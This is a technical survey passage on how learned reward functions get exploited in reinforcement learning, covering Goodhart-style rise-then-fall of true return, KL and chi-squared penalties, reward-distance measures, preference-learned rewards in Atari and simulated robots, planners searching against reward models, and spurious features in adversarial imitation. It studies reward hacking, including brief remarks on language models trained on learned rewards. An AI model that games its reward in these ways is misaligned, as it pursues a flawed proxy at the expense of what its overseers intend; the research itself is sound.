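$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the regret. The first bracket is how much the model underrates the best policy, and the second is how much it overrates the policy that the agent follows. Either can account for the whole regret, but overrating is easier to correct because the agent keeps returning to overrated states, where people can notice the error and fix it with new comparisons. The agent avoids underrated states, so new clips don't show them and no label corrects the error.

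Suppose the navigation task has two equally close goals, one worth 1 and the other worth 3, and the reward model scores the second at 0. The agent walks to the first goal and earns a third of what it could. Its behaviour still looks competent, its return under the reward model equals its true return, and every new comparison of its clips agrees with the model.

When a reward model fails to reward a good state, it underrates that state, and the error can go unnoticed because the agent may never go there. The error may still show up if an untrained agent reaches the state by moving at random, or if a demonstration includes it. A missing penalty can be easier to notice, because the model then overrates a bad state and the agent may well enter it.

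### How the true return rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why optimising an imperfect reward often helps at first. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. A reward therefore defines a direction in the space of frequencies, and optimisation moves the policy as far as possible in that direction.

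In a simple example, an agent divides its time between job A, job B and idling. The true reward is 2 per unit of time on A and 1 on B, and the learned reward swaps these two values. The agent starts with 10% of its time on each job, for a true reward of 0.3, and changes its schedule in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest. At first it idles less, and both rewards rise. When no idle time is left, it spends 37% of its time on A and 63% on B, and the true reward is 1.37. From then on, the agent can raise the learned reward only by moving time from A to B. It ends up doing only B, and the true reward falls to 1.

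The true return can also rise and then fall whenever there are limits on what the agent can do. As long as the policy can move in any direction, the true return rises if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a limit, it has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true return. Karwowski and colleagues optimised random pairs of rewards in small simulated environments and found a rise followed by a fall in 19.3% of experiments. Language models trained on learned rewards have shown the same pattern.

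Someone who knows an upper bound on the angle can stop optimizing before the true return falls. The rule is to stop once the gain in learned return, per unit of change in the occupancy measure, drops below a threshold that depends on the angle. This prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as the return under any true reward within the angle could start to fall. For a real task the bound has to be estimated, and if the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

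### What a penalty for leaving a reference policy repairs

A more common precaution is to subtract a penalty as the agent moves away from a reference policy, often the one that produced the training data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for one such penalty. Let $r$ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Let $\hat g$ and $g$ be the new policy's gains over the reference policy in average learned and true reward per step, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

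$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\hat g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

$\chi^2$ is the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the reference policy's frequency for each state and action, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1. The guarantee requires that $r$ is positive and that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does.

For the model that is right on 99.9% of states, suppose that half of the recorded states have a true reward of 1 and the rest, including all the overrated ones, have a true reward of 0. The correlation is then 0.84. A policy that spends all its time in the overrated states visits them 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, so $\chi^2$ is 999. It gains 16.3 standard deviations of learned reward, but the square-root term is 17.1. The right-hand side is therefore negative, and an optimiser that maximises it would not choose this policy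 over the reference policy, for which both terms are zero.

Language model training usually penalises the KL divergence instead, which grows slowly because it is the average logarithm of a similar ratio. If the overrated states were a thousand times rarer, the KL divergence of the bad policy would only double, from 6.9 to 13.8, while the square root of $\chi^2$ would go from 32 to 1,000.

Kwa and colleagues show how serious this weakness can be. If learned rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy need be no better than the reference policy. For example, let the probability of a learned reward above $t$ be $1/t^2$. A policy that raises the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% gains at least 10 in average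 reward, for a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that instead raises the probability of rewards above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also gains at least 10, and its KL divergence is only about 0.00015. ($\chi^2$ is about 100 for both.)

If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward under a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty's weight goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two open reward models for language and found them mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. However, they doubt that the errors are independent, and conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason training on flawed reward models works as well as it does. The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't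 prove that training will find one.

The effect of a penalty also depends on what it compares. The usual penalty compares the agent's action probabilities in each state with those of the reference policy. This is enough for a single answer from a language model, but over a long task, small changes in the actions can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties on action probabilities give a general lower limit on the true return. In one of their experiments, a program gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients under a hand-written reward that overweighted the cost of insulin. The reference policy had a true return of −73 (in thousands), and training without a penalty reduced it to −599. Training with a KL penalty on actions gave −73, no improvement over the reference policy. Training with the $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions gave −48,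 close to the −43 from training on the true reward. These results use the best weight for each penalty, chosen using the true reward, which would not be available in a real task.

None of these penalties corrects an underestimate. If the reference policy seldom visits the goal worth 3, a penalty further discourages the agent from going there.

### Measuring the difference between two rewards

When the true reward is known, the obvious test of a learned reward is to train a policy on it and measure the true return. This takes a lot of compute, and a bad result may come from the training algorithm rather than the learned reward. Even a good result may not carry over to other environments. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a model that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state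 the user likes least.

They therefore devised the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two rewards directly and which Tien and colleagues later applied to misidentified rewards. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a coverage distribution, which is a source of transitions on which to compare the rewards, such as the transitions of an agent that moves at random. Take distributions of states and actions from the same data.
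2. Canonicalise each reward, which means replacing it with a standard version that is free of shaping. With $S$, $A$ and $S'$ drawn independently from those distributions, the standard version is
$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$
3. Compute the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution.
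4. Convert it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

We can check step 2 with a reward that consists only of shaping, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. If $m$ is the average potential, the four terms are $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, $\gamma^2 m-\gamma\Phi(s')$, $\Phi(s)-\gamma m$, and $\gamma m-\gamma^2 m$, which add up to zero. Correlation also ignores scale, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite rewards.

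A small EPIC distance $D$ limits the regret. In a finite environment, the regret is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ has to be large enough that $K$ times the coverage probability of any transition is at least its probability, at any time step, under the optimal policies for both rewards. If the learned reward's optimal policy always makes a transition that has a coverage probability of 0.001, $K$ is at least 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is then at least 160,000 times the size of the reward times the distance, which is too loose to be of practical use unless the distance is minute.

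Gleave and colleagues tested how their measure of the distance between rewards depends on coverage, using a reward they built to defeat it. In a maze with a wall, this reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 with coverage from a random policy, less than the 0.036 for a reward fitted by regression, and 0.00005 with coverage from an expert. Yet policies trained on it had a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the regression reward and −5.2 for the true reward. The distance rose to 0.397 only when the coverage mixed random and expert behaviour, which together often got round the wall and strayed from the path.

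Another problem with using EPIC on learned rewards is that step 2 pairs states at random, so the model has to score impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room. No training data constrain those scores. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduced DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which draws the next states from a model of the environment instead. On a simulated arm, a reward fitted by regression led to a true return of 82 and one fitted to preferences led to 33, but EPIC gave them distances from the true reward of 0.182 and 0.165, which put the worse one slightly closer. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064, though the small gap barely reflects how much worse the second policy was. DARD also relies on the environment staying the same, and it works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have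 nearly the same reward.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also take the environment as fixed. Skalse and colleagues canonicalise each reward to remove shaping and the redistribution of reward among an action's outcomes, divide the result by its size, and measure the distance between the two results. In finite environments, the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, as a share of the range of possible returns, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret. EPIC has no such lower bound. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

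In large environments, STARC also has to be estimated from samples. On a simulated arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the exact distance is 0. The estimates still ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, from the shaped copy to the exact opposite, which had an estimated distance of 1.71. An estimate from samples can also miss a rare overrated state, just as a test set can. All three distances also require the true reward. When it is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another, because a result that several methods agree on is more likely to be right. This helps less if all the methods learned from data with the same spurious correlation.

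## Rewards learned from preferences

Agents have exploited rewards learned from preferences since researchers first used the method with deep networks. When Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons collected at the start of training, their agents for the video game Pong sometimes avoided losing points but didn't score any, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. A program with access to the score had supplied the labels, so human error wasn't the cause. The model had learned only part of the true reward from the early comparisons, apparently missing the reward for winning a point.

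### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested what happens when a good reward model is no longer updated. They first trained agents on nine Atari games, starting from human demonstrations and updating the reward model during training with up to 6,800 labels. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent with it. The new agent did not do significantly better on any game, even though its reward model was already trained, and it did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the return under the learned reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

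Part of the cause was the timing of the learned reward. When a program supplied the labels, it generally followed the game score well over 1,000 steps, but the learned reward matched the score less closely over 25 steps, the length of a labelled clip. An agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a model rewards approaching a treasure instead of picking it up, the agent can approach it repeatedly. Pairwise labels also give little information about the size of a reward, because the label is the same whether a clip with a reward of 10 is compared with one of 11 or one of 100.

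Fresh labels closed these loopholes. Once an exploit became common in the agent's behaviour, it appeared in the clips being compared, and the new labels marked it as worse. In some runs, scores still dropped temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

Fresh labels could not correct for a labeller who wanted something other than a high score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human annotator penalized deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. Plain labelling mistakes, at the 5% to 10% rate that Ibarz and colleagues observed, did little harm in most games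 but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Three simulated robot tasks

Tien and colleagues made the first systematic study of these failures, using simulated robots. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it has to scratch a spot on a patient's arm.

The researchers gave reward learning favourable conditions. They trained an expert on the true reward and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones to produce trajectories of very different quality. A program then compared every pair among 324 trajectories (52,326 comparisons) and always picked the one with the higher true return. The reward model's input contained everything needed to work out the true reward. The model was a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and it was tested on 1,770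 comparisons among 60 other trajectories. The researchers then trained one policy on the frozen learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward | Learned return, trained on learned reward | Learned return, trained on true reward |
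|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The learned returns show that poor optimisation did not cause the failure. In Feeding, the reward model assigns a return of 277 to the policy trained on it and only 124 to the policy trained on the true reward, although their true returns are −27 and 129. If training had failed to optimise the learned reward, the policy trained on it would have had the lower learned return.

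The same check gave the opposite result on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 33% of trials, compared with 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. But the reward model fitted to the most data scored the first policy at 191 and the second at 816, so this time the optimiser had failed and the learned reward was roughly correct. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the model's inputs.

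Extra data of the same kind helped more in some tasks than in others. In Feeding, the success rate rose from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with all 52,326. In Reacher, it rose only from 0.040 to 0.100, and the true return fell from −13 to −43 even though test accuracy improved from 93.9% to 96.6%.

### Spinning, overshooting and flailing

The true reward in Reacher is the negative distance to the target minus a penalty for torque. The reward model's input also included joint angles, angular velocities and the target's coordinates. These are nuisance features, which Tien and colleagues call distractors.

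A saliency map, which shows how strongly each input affects the score, showed that the reward model had learned the slight correlation between speed and reward and gave a small reward for angular velocity. Such a small effect hardly matters on the training data, but it can dominate the score once an agent increases the feature enough. Suppose the model adds 0.01 per unit of speed, and speeds in the data go up to 5. Speed then adds at most 0.05 per step and rarely decides a comparison, but an arm that spins at a speed of 200 gains 2 per step. The model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it ranked a folded arm that spins well above both. It also rewarded torque at the second joint at nearly every step, where the true reward penalizes it.

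Feeding failed because the learned reward kept increasing with the signed distance even as the spoon moved behind the patient's head. The saliency map shows that this distance has a positive effect on the reward throughout, although the effect should change sign at the mouth.

The scratching robot's reward model had a similar problem with signed distance, and it also put too much weight on the commands for the last two joints of the arm. The resulting policy tried to keep the tool near the itch while turning the last section of the arm in circles.

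Tien and colleagues found that the Reacher policy improved drastically when they removed the distractors from the input, and did worse the more distractors they left in. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involves a feature that the reward model needs. Deleting irrelevant inputs therefore works well when they are the problem, but someone has to know which inputs are irrelevant, and a relevant one can still enter the reward in the wrong way.

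### Noisy labels and larger networks

In principle, random labelling errors average out as the amount of data grows. Tien and colleagues tested this with four simulated labellers. The first chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it made mistakes mostly on pairs with similar rewards. The second gave less weight to the earlier parts of a trajectory, the third skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and the fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

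With labels from the Bradley–Terry labeller or the one that skipped pairs, reward models had test accuracy at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies performed far worse. Fewer than 3% of the Bradley–Terry labeller's answers were wrong. Adding more of its labels seemed to make the policies worse, as did leaving distractors in the input. Across these experiments, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models trained on less data that reached 98.5%.

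Larger networks didn't reliably help either. With the largest dataset, performance on Feeding improved steadily as the network grew, but performance on Reacher improved at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. On small datasets, larger networks did worse.

To see what was going on, Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards, once on the kind of states the reward model had learned from and once on the states that agents visited during reinforcement learning:

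| Reward model | Distance on reward-learning states | Distance on reinforcement-learning states |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Three hidden layers of 256 units | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, Bradley–Terry labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network is closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the reward-learning states, but further from it on the states the agent visits. The same is true of noisy labels compared with perfect ones, although those gaps are small for an average over three seeds. Someone who measured the distance only on the reward-learning states would choose the wrong model in both comparisons. Gleave and colleagues had demonstrated this dependence on coverage with an artificial reward, but here it arose from ordinary training.

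### Food that the reward model cannot see

In another version of Feeding, Tien and colleagues removed food information from the reward model's input, so the model could no longer distinguish food in the mouth from food on the floor. The policy trained on this reward moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. Its success rate was 0.040, compared with 0.973 for a policy trained with a reward model that received all the causal features.

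A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, because the true reward still depended on where the food ended up. An agent can therefore act well with much less information than its reward model needs to score its behavior.

The 0.973 is puzzling, since the main experiment also gave the reward model full information and reached only 0.603. Tien and colleagues don't explain the difference. A larger reward network is one possible reason, because Feeding with the largest dataset was the only case that improved steadily with network size, but they don't say which network produced the 0.973. Neither number should be treated as the success rate of preference learning on this task, but the gap between 0.040 and 0.973 is still good evidence that hiding the food matters.

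The EPIC distance did reveal this error on the reward-learning states, where it was 0.684 without the food information and 0.165 with it. Comparing recorded trajectories can expose a missing input if the trajectories differ in the amount of food delivered.

### A scratch that earns nothing

Itch Scratching is harder to repair because the true reward combines several conditions. The tool has to touch the skin near the itch, far enough from the previous contact point, without pressing too hard. The reward model's input included the tool's current and previous positions and forces, which is enough information to recognise a scratch.

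The policies still didn't scratch after Tien and colleagues used more data, a larger network, perfect labels and full information, and removed the distractors. Performance improved drastically only when they added an input called "scratched", which indicates whether the robot has just performed the scratching motion correctly.

This looks like a missing reward. The model rewards being near the itch and certain joint commands, which correlate with success throughout a trajectory, but it seems to give little or no reward for the brief scratch itself. Tien and colleagues suspect that networks more easily learn to use a few variables that always correlate with reward than a combination of many variables that matter only in certain contexts. The saliency map fits this explanation, since the effect of each input stays roughly constant over time. The evidence for a missing reward is indirect, though,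 because they did not compare the learned reward just before and just after a scratch.

The repair also removes much of the reason for learning the reward. To compute "scratched", a programmer has to define what counts as a scratch, which is the hardest part of writing the reward by hand. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) starts from a hand-written reward and uses preferences only to learn a correction that is added to it. A hand-written reward can lead to very bad policies even if it is wrong on only a few transitions, so there may be much less to learn for the correction than for a complete reward model. However, the method requires a designer who can write a reasonable first version.

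### Penalties and fresh labels

Misidentified rewards tend to lead agents away from the training data. In Feeding, a symmetric version of the KL divergence between the training data and the policy's behaviour was 4.7 when the reward model received the food information and 45.7 when it did not. Tien and colleagues tried to correct this by penalising the agent for leaving the data. They trained a discriminator to distinguish state-action pairs in the reward model's training data from those in reinforcement learning, used its output to estimate the KL divergence, and subtracted the estimate from the learned reward.

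Tien and colleagues tried penalty weights between 0.01 and 10, but none helped, and the policies got even worse. They think the agent also exploited the discriminator, which is plausible because the discriminator is another learned network and stayed fixed while the agent trained. Laidlaw and colleagues proved their guarantee for the true divergence, not for an estimate that the agent can exploit. This failure is therefore weak evidence against penalties in general, and Tien and colleagues expect that other versions could work.

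They also collected new preference labels during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old trajectories, and trained the reward model and the policy a little further. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly.

This conflicts with what Ibarz and colleagues found on Atari. Tien and colleagues describe their experiment as preliminary and don't identify the cause. One difference is that they started from a reward model already fitted to a fixed dataset, while in the Atari experiments 6,300 of the 6,800 labels came from the agent's own behaviour during training. Fresh labels evidently help in some cases, but they don't guarantee that a flawed initial reward model will be corrected.

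### Separating colour from size

More recent experiments on simulated robots confirm the basic problem and suggest some ways to reduce it. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for any one task, the larger cube always had the same colour. After training, they swapped the colours.

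Before the swap, standard reward models that took images as input ranked 83% to 100% of held-out comparisons correctly, depending on the task. After it, accuracy was 61% for pushing a cube, 46% for placing, 17% for picking up and 5% for pulling. An accuracy of 5% means the model almost always favoured the smaller cube, evidently because of its colour. The effect was milder for models that took a numerical description of the state as input, which were 54% to 99% accurate.

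Hwang and colleagues then attached a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector, and the reward network turns each trajectory into a vector of the same length. The method splits the trajectory's vector into a part along the reason's vector and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the preference and discourages differences in the remainder. With images from all four tasks, accuracy after the swap was 96% to 100%, compared with 53% to 87% for a standard model trained on the same tasks.

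A reason alone wouldn't ensure that the network learned size rather than colour. If the larger cube were always red in training, the network could encode redness in the direction for "larger" and fit the data equally well. But the larger cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two, while the reason stayed the same, so colour could not explain all the preferences. The standard model had access to the same variation but made less use of it. In a version with two tasks, increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task improved the standard model only marginally. A program generated both the labels and the reasons, so the experiments don't show how well the method would handle vague or mistaken reasons from people.

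Another option is to let a person change the scene. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) uses corrections instead of pairwise preferences. When someone pulls a robot arm away from a laptop with a cup next to it, the arm moves away from both objects, and none of the tested models could learn from such corrections that only the laptop mattered. When the correction was to move the laptop while the robot repeated the same motion, one of the models learned roughly the right rule. That model's input already described the arm's position relative to each object. Others given the same edits learned to avoid too wide an area or failed to connect the rule with the laptop. The researchers produced the corrections themselves, so this is only a small demonstration of changing one feature while leaving the rest alone.

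### Planners that search against a learned reward

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) shows that a robot can exploit a reward model just by planning with it, without the million steps of training that Tien and colleagues' agents had. At every step, the planner samples 256 sequences of 20 actions, all variations on what a cloned policy (one trained to imitate demonstrations) would do. It scores each sequence with the reward model, averages the sequences with more weight on the higher-scoring ones, and carries out the first action of the average. A "hard" search puts nearly all the weight on the highest scores. The planner uses the true simulator to predict the results of its actions, so prediction errors cannot have caused the failures.

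In one task, a robot has to open a drawer. The cloned policy can already do this, and a hard search on the true reward does it better:

| Method | Held-out accuracy of reward model | True return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | not applicable | 898 | 10 of 10 runs |
| Hard search, true reward | not applicable | 1,090 | 10 of 10 runs |
| Hard search, 500 labels from a program | 0.88 | 504 | 11 of 20 runs |
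| Hard search, 300 labels from a person | 0.97 | 216 | 0 of 20 runs |

Bakshi and Bose found that the most accurate reward model gave the worst result, and they traced this to 55 pairs that the person had marked as too close to call. When they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, a hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they left out the 55 close pairs. Leaving out 55 random pairs instead again gave 6 of 10, so the number of labels was not the cause. A planner chooses among slight variations of one plan, so it depends on the comparisons that people find hardest. This may also be why the Bradley–Terry labels were so harmful in Tien and colleagues' experiments, since their few errors were mostly on close pairs.

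Bakshi and Bose also derive a bound that resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee. Let $\hat\Delta$ and $\Delta$ be the gains in learned and true return from the planner's weights, compared with weighting all sampled plans equally, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the reward model's error across those plans. Then

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \hat\Delta - \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the planner's weights are from equal. If the planner puts all its weight on the best of 256 plans, $\chi^2$ is 255, so the plan's learned advantage has to exceed about 16 times $\sigma$ to guarantee an improvement. Held-out accuracy gives little indication of $\sigma$, because the held-out pairs aren't the plans that the planner compares. The reward model with an accuracy of 0.88 had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return across the planner's own samples.

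One can estimate this correlation by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's samples and then limit the search accordingly. When the rankings were based on the true reward, the robot succeeded in every run of the drawer task and of another task, sliding a plate. However, its return was 6% to 14% below that of the cloned policy, so the planner would have done better without searching. Human rankings were less reliable. The drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs when the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the samples, but in all 10 when another person ranked them. Correcting for the many ties in the first person's rankings also raised the result to 10 of 10.

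Search against a learned reward isn't always harmful. In a window-opening task, it beat the unsearched average however many labels the model had. With 2,000 labels, it became safe on the drawer task but not on the plate task. The human labels came from only two people, the researchers themselves, and all the robots were simulated.

The most effective change was to label the planner's own trajectories. Bakshi and Bose kept the total at 500 labels from a program but used half of them on these trajectories, which raised the true return of a hard search on the drawer task from 504 to 834. When they also trained five reward models and lowered the score wherever the models disagreed, the return was 975 and the drawer opened in all 10 runs, about as good as with 2,000 labels collected in advance.

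## Rewards learned by telling experts from agents

Adversarial imitation trains a discriminator to distinguish an expert's recorded behaviour from the agent's, and derives the reward from it. The method needs only recordings of an expert, whereas learning from preferences requires someone to compare attempts at a task. Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version, Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), in 2016. GAIL keeps retraining the discriminator on the agent's latest behaviour, so the reward changes throughout training.

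Let $D(s)$ be the estimated probability that observation $s$ came from the expert. In the version that Żołna and colleagues used, the discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{expert}}[\log D(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{agent}}[\log(1-D(s))]$$

and the agent's reward is

$$R(s) = -\log(1-D(s))$$

An observation that clearly came from the agent, with $D$ near 0, gets a reward near 0. One that could equally have come from the expert or the agent, with $D = 0.5$, gets 0.69, and one with $D = 0.9$ gets 2.30.

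### Why success weakens the reward

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a block, and its gripper is a slightly different colour from the one in the recordings. The reward can then fail in five steps:

1. At first the agent rarely lifts the block. A lifted block is good evidence that a frame came from the expert, so lifting earns a high reward.
2. The agent learns to lift. Lifted blocks become common in its own data and no longer distinguish the expert.
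3. The discriminator can still improve its objective by using the gripper's colour, so it comes to depend on colour more and more.
4. The agent can't change the colour, so all its frames get a low score, whether or not it lifts the block.
5. Lifting earns hardly any more than doing nothing, and performance gets worse.

The second step would be harmless on its own. If the agent matched the expert in every respect, the best discriminator would output 0.5 everywhere. If the agent then lifted less often, lifting would earn extra reward again. An irrelevant difference between the agent and the expert weakens this correction by an amount we can calculate. The discriminator that maximises the objective is $D = p_E/(p_E+p_A)$, where $p_E$ and $p_A$ are the frequencies of the observation in the expert's and the agent's data. The reward is then $\log(1 + p_E/p_A)$.

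Suppose the expert holds the block in half of its frames. All the agent's frames have some irrelevant feature, which has nothing to do with holding the block and is rarer in the expert's frames. The extra reward for a frame in which the agent holds the block is then:

| Agent holds the block in | No irrelevant difference | Feature 9 times as common in agent's frames | Feature 999 times as common |
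|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of frames | 3.52 | 1.83 | 0.05 |
| 40% of frames | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| 50% of frames | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GAIL's method comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a discriminator trains an image generator. Żołna and colleagues point out that the problem may be worse for robots. An image generator controls every pixel and can remove anything that distinguishes its images from real ones, but a robot can't control the lighting or where the objects start.

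### A darker gripper and two extra blocks

Żołna and colleagues tested this with two simulated robot arms, a Jaco and a Sawyer, and 100 human demonstrations per task. The agents learned from camera images. The true reward was 1 for each step in which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode, and was used only to evaluate GAIL and its variants.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to lift a red block. Its gripper was dark in the demonstrations but light during training, and this change made GAIL worse at lifting. Real robots can change in a similar way through scratches and wear.

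In another case, the robot looked the same, but there were two extra blocks on the table. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. To confirm this, the researchers started the agent's training episodes from those same positions, so that the positions no longer identified the expert, and GAIL did much better.

Held-out data also revealed the memorisation. The discriminator scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but scored 25 new demonstrations below 0.5, as if they came from the agent. A test like this wouldn't detect reliance on the gripper's colour, because new demonstrations from the same robot would also show a dark gripper.

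### Making the discriminator forget

Żołna and colleagues propose Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL), which uses two constraining sets of frames, one from the demonstrations and one from the agent's episodes, chosen so that only irrelevant features distinguish them. They used the first 10 frames of each episode, when the arm has hardly begun the task. If the discriminator can tell the two sets apart, it must be using features such as colour or starting positions.

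Let $G$ be the GAIL objective on a batch of frames, and let $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ be batches from the two constraining sets. TRAIL trains the discriminator to maximise

$$G(s_E, s_A) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)\ge \tfrac12\big]\,G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)$$

If the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, the second term reverses the objective on those frames, which trains the discriminator to misclassify them. When accuracy on them falls below one half, the term switches off. Otherwise, the discriminator could learn to misclassify every early frame, which would still require using the gripper's colour, but with the labels swapped.

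TRAIL also stops episodes early, so that successes stay rare in the agent's data and still distinguish the expert from the agent. It restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has been above the episode's running median for 10 steps in a row. With this change alone, GAIL reached human performance on three tasks with the Jaco arm. Stopping based on the true reward worked even better, but that reward is not available in practice.

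The next table gives the best average return in the first 12 hours of training. Augmentation means randomly distorting the images, for example by cropping them or changing their brightness.

| Task | GAIL with early stopping | Same, no augmentation | TRAIL | Same, no augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | about 165 | about 115 | about 155 | about 165 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | about 30 | about 5 | about 180 | about 10 |

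The constraining sets make no clear difference on the plain task, but they make a large difference when there are extra blocks. They are not sufficient by themselves, since TRAIL also fails with the extra blocks if the images aren't augmented.

Żołna and colleagues also tested four tasks without deliberately adding a spurious feature. TRAIL reached the expert's level on all of them, while GAIL with early stopping did worse on each and failed completely at inserting a block. An agent trained on the true reward solved only the lifting task, probably because it seldom completed the others by chance and so seldom received any reward. A learned reward can therefore be more useful for training than the true one, provided it depends on the right features.

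TRAIL's main limitation is that someone has to find frames that contain no information about the task. Early frames also don't show irrelevant differences that appear later, such as a shadow that falls on the table only at the end of the demonstrations.

### Whether a general regulariser would be enough

Żołna and colleagues argue that general regularisation can't solve this problem. To reward lifting, the discriminator has to extract the red block's position from the image. The positions of the other blocks are the same kind of information, so a penalty that makes the network simpler or smoother can't remove them and keep the red block's position. When features coincide in the data, something has to be added to show which one matters.

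General restrictions on the discriminator can make memorisation harder without preventing it. In the experiments in "Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" (TRAIL), spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change, did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed with extra blocks. A very small discriminator that used fixed random image features did reasonably well on the same task, although TRAIL was clearly better.

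Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, propose a regulariser that appears to be a counterexample. It looks for features whose relation to the expert label stays the same across settings, such as different demonstrators. For each setting $e$, the discriminator minimises

$$L^e(D) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, L^e(w\cdot D)\big|_{w=1}\big\rVert^2$$

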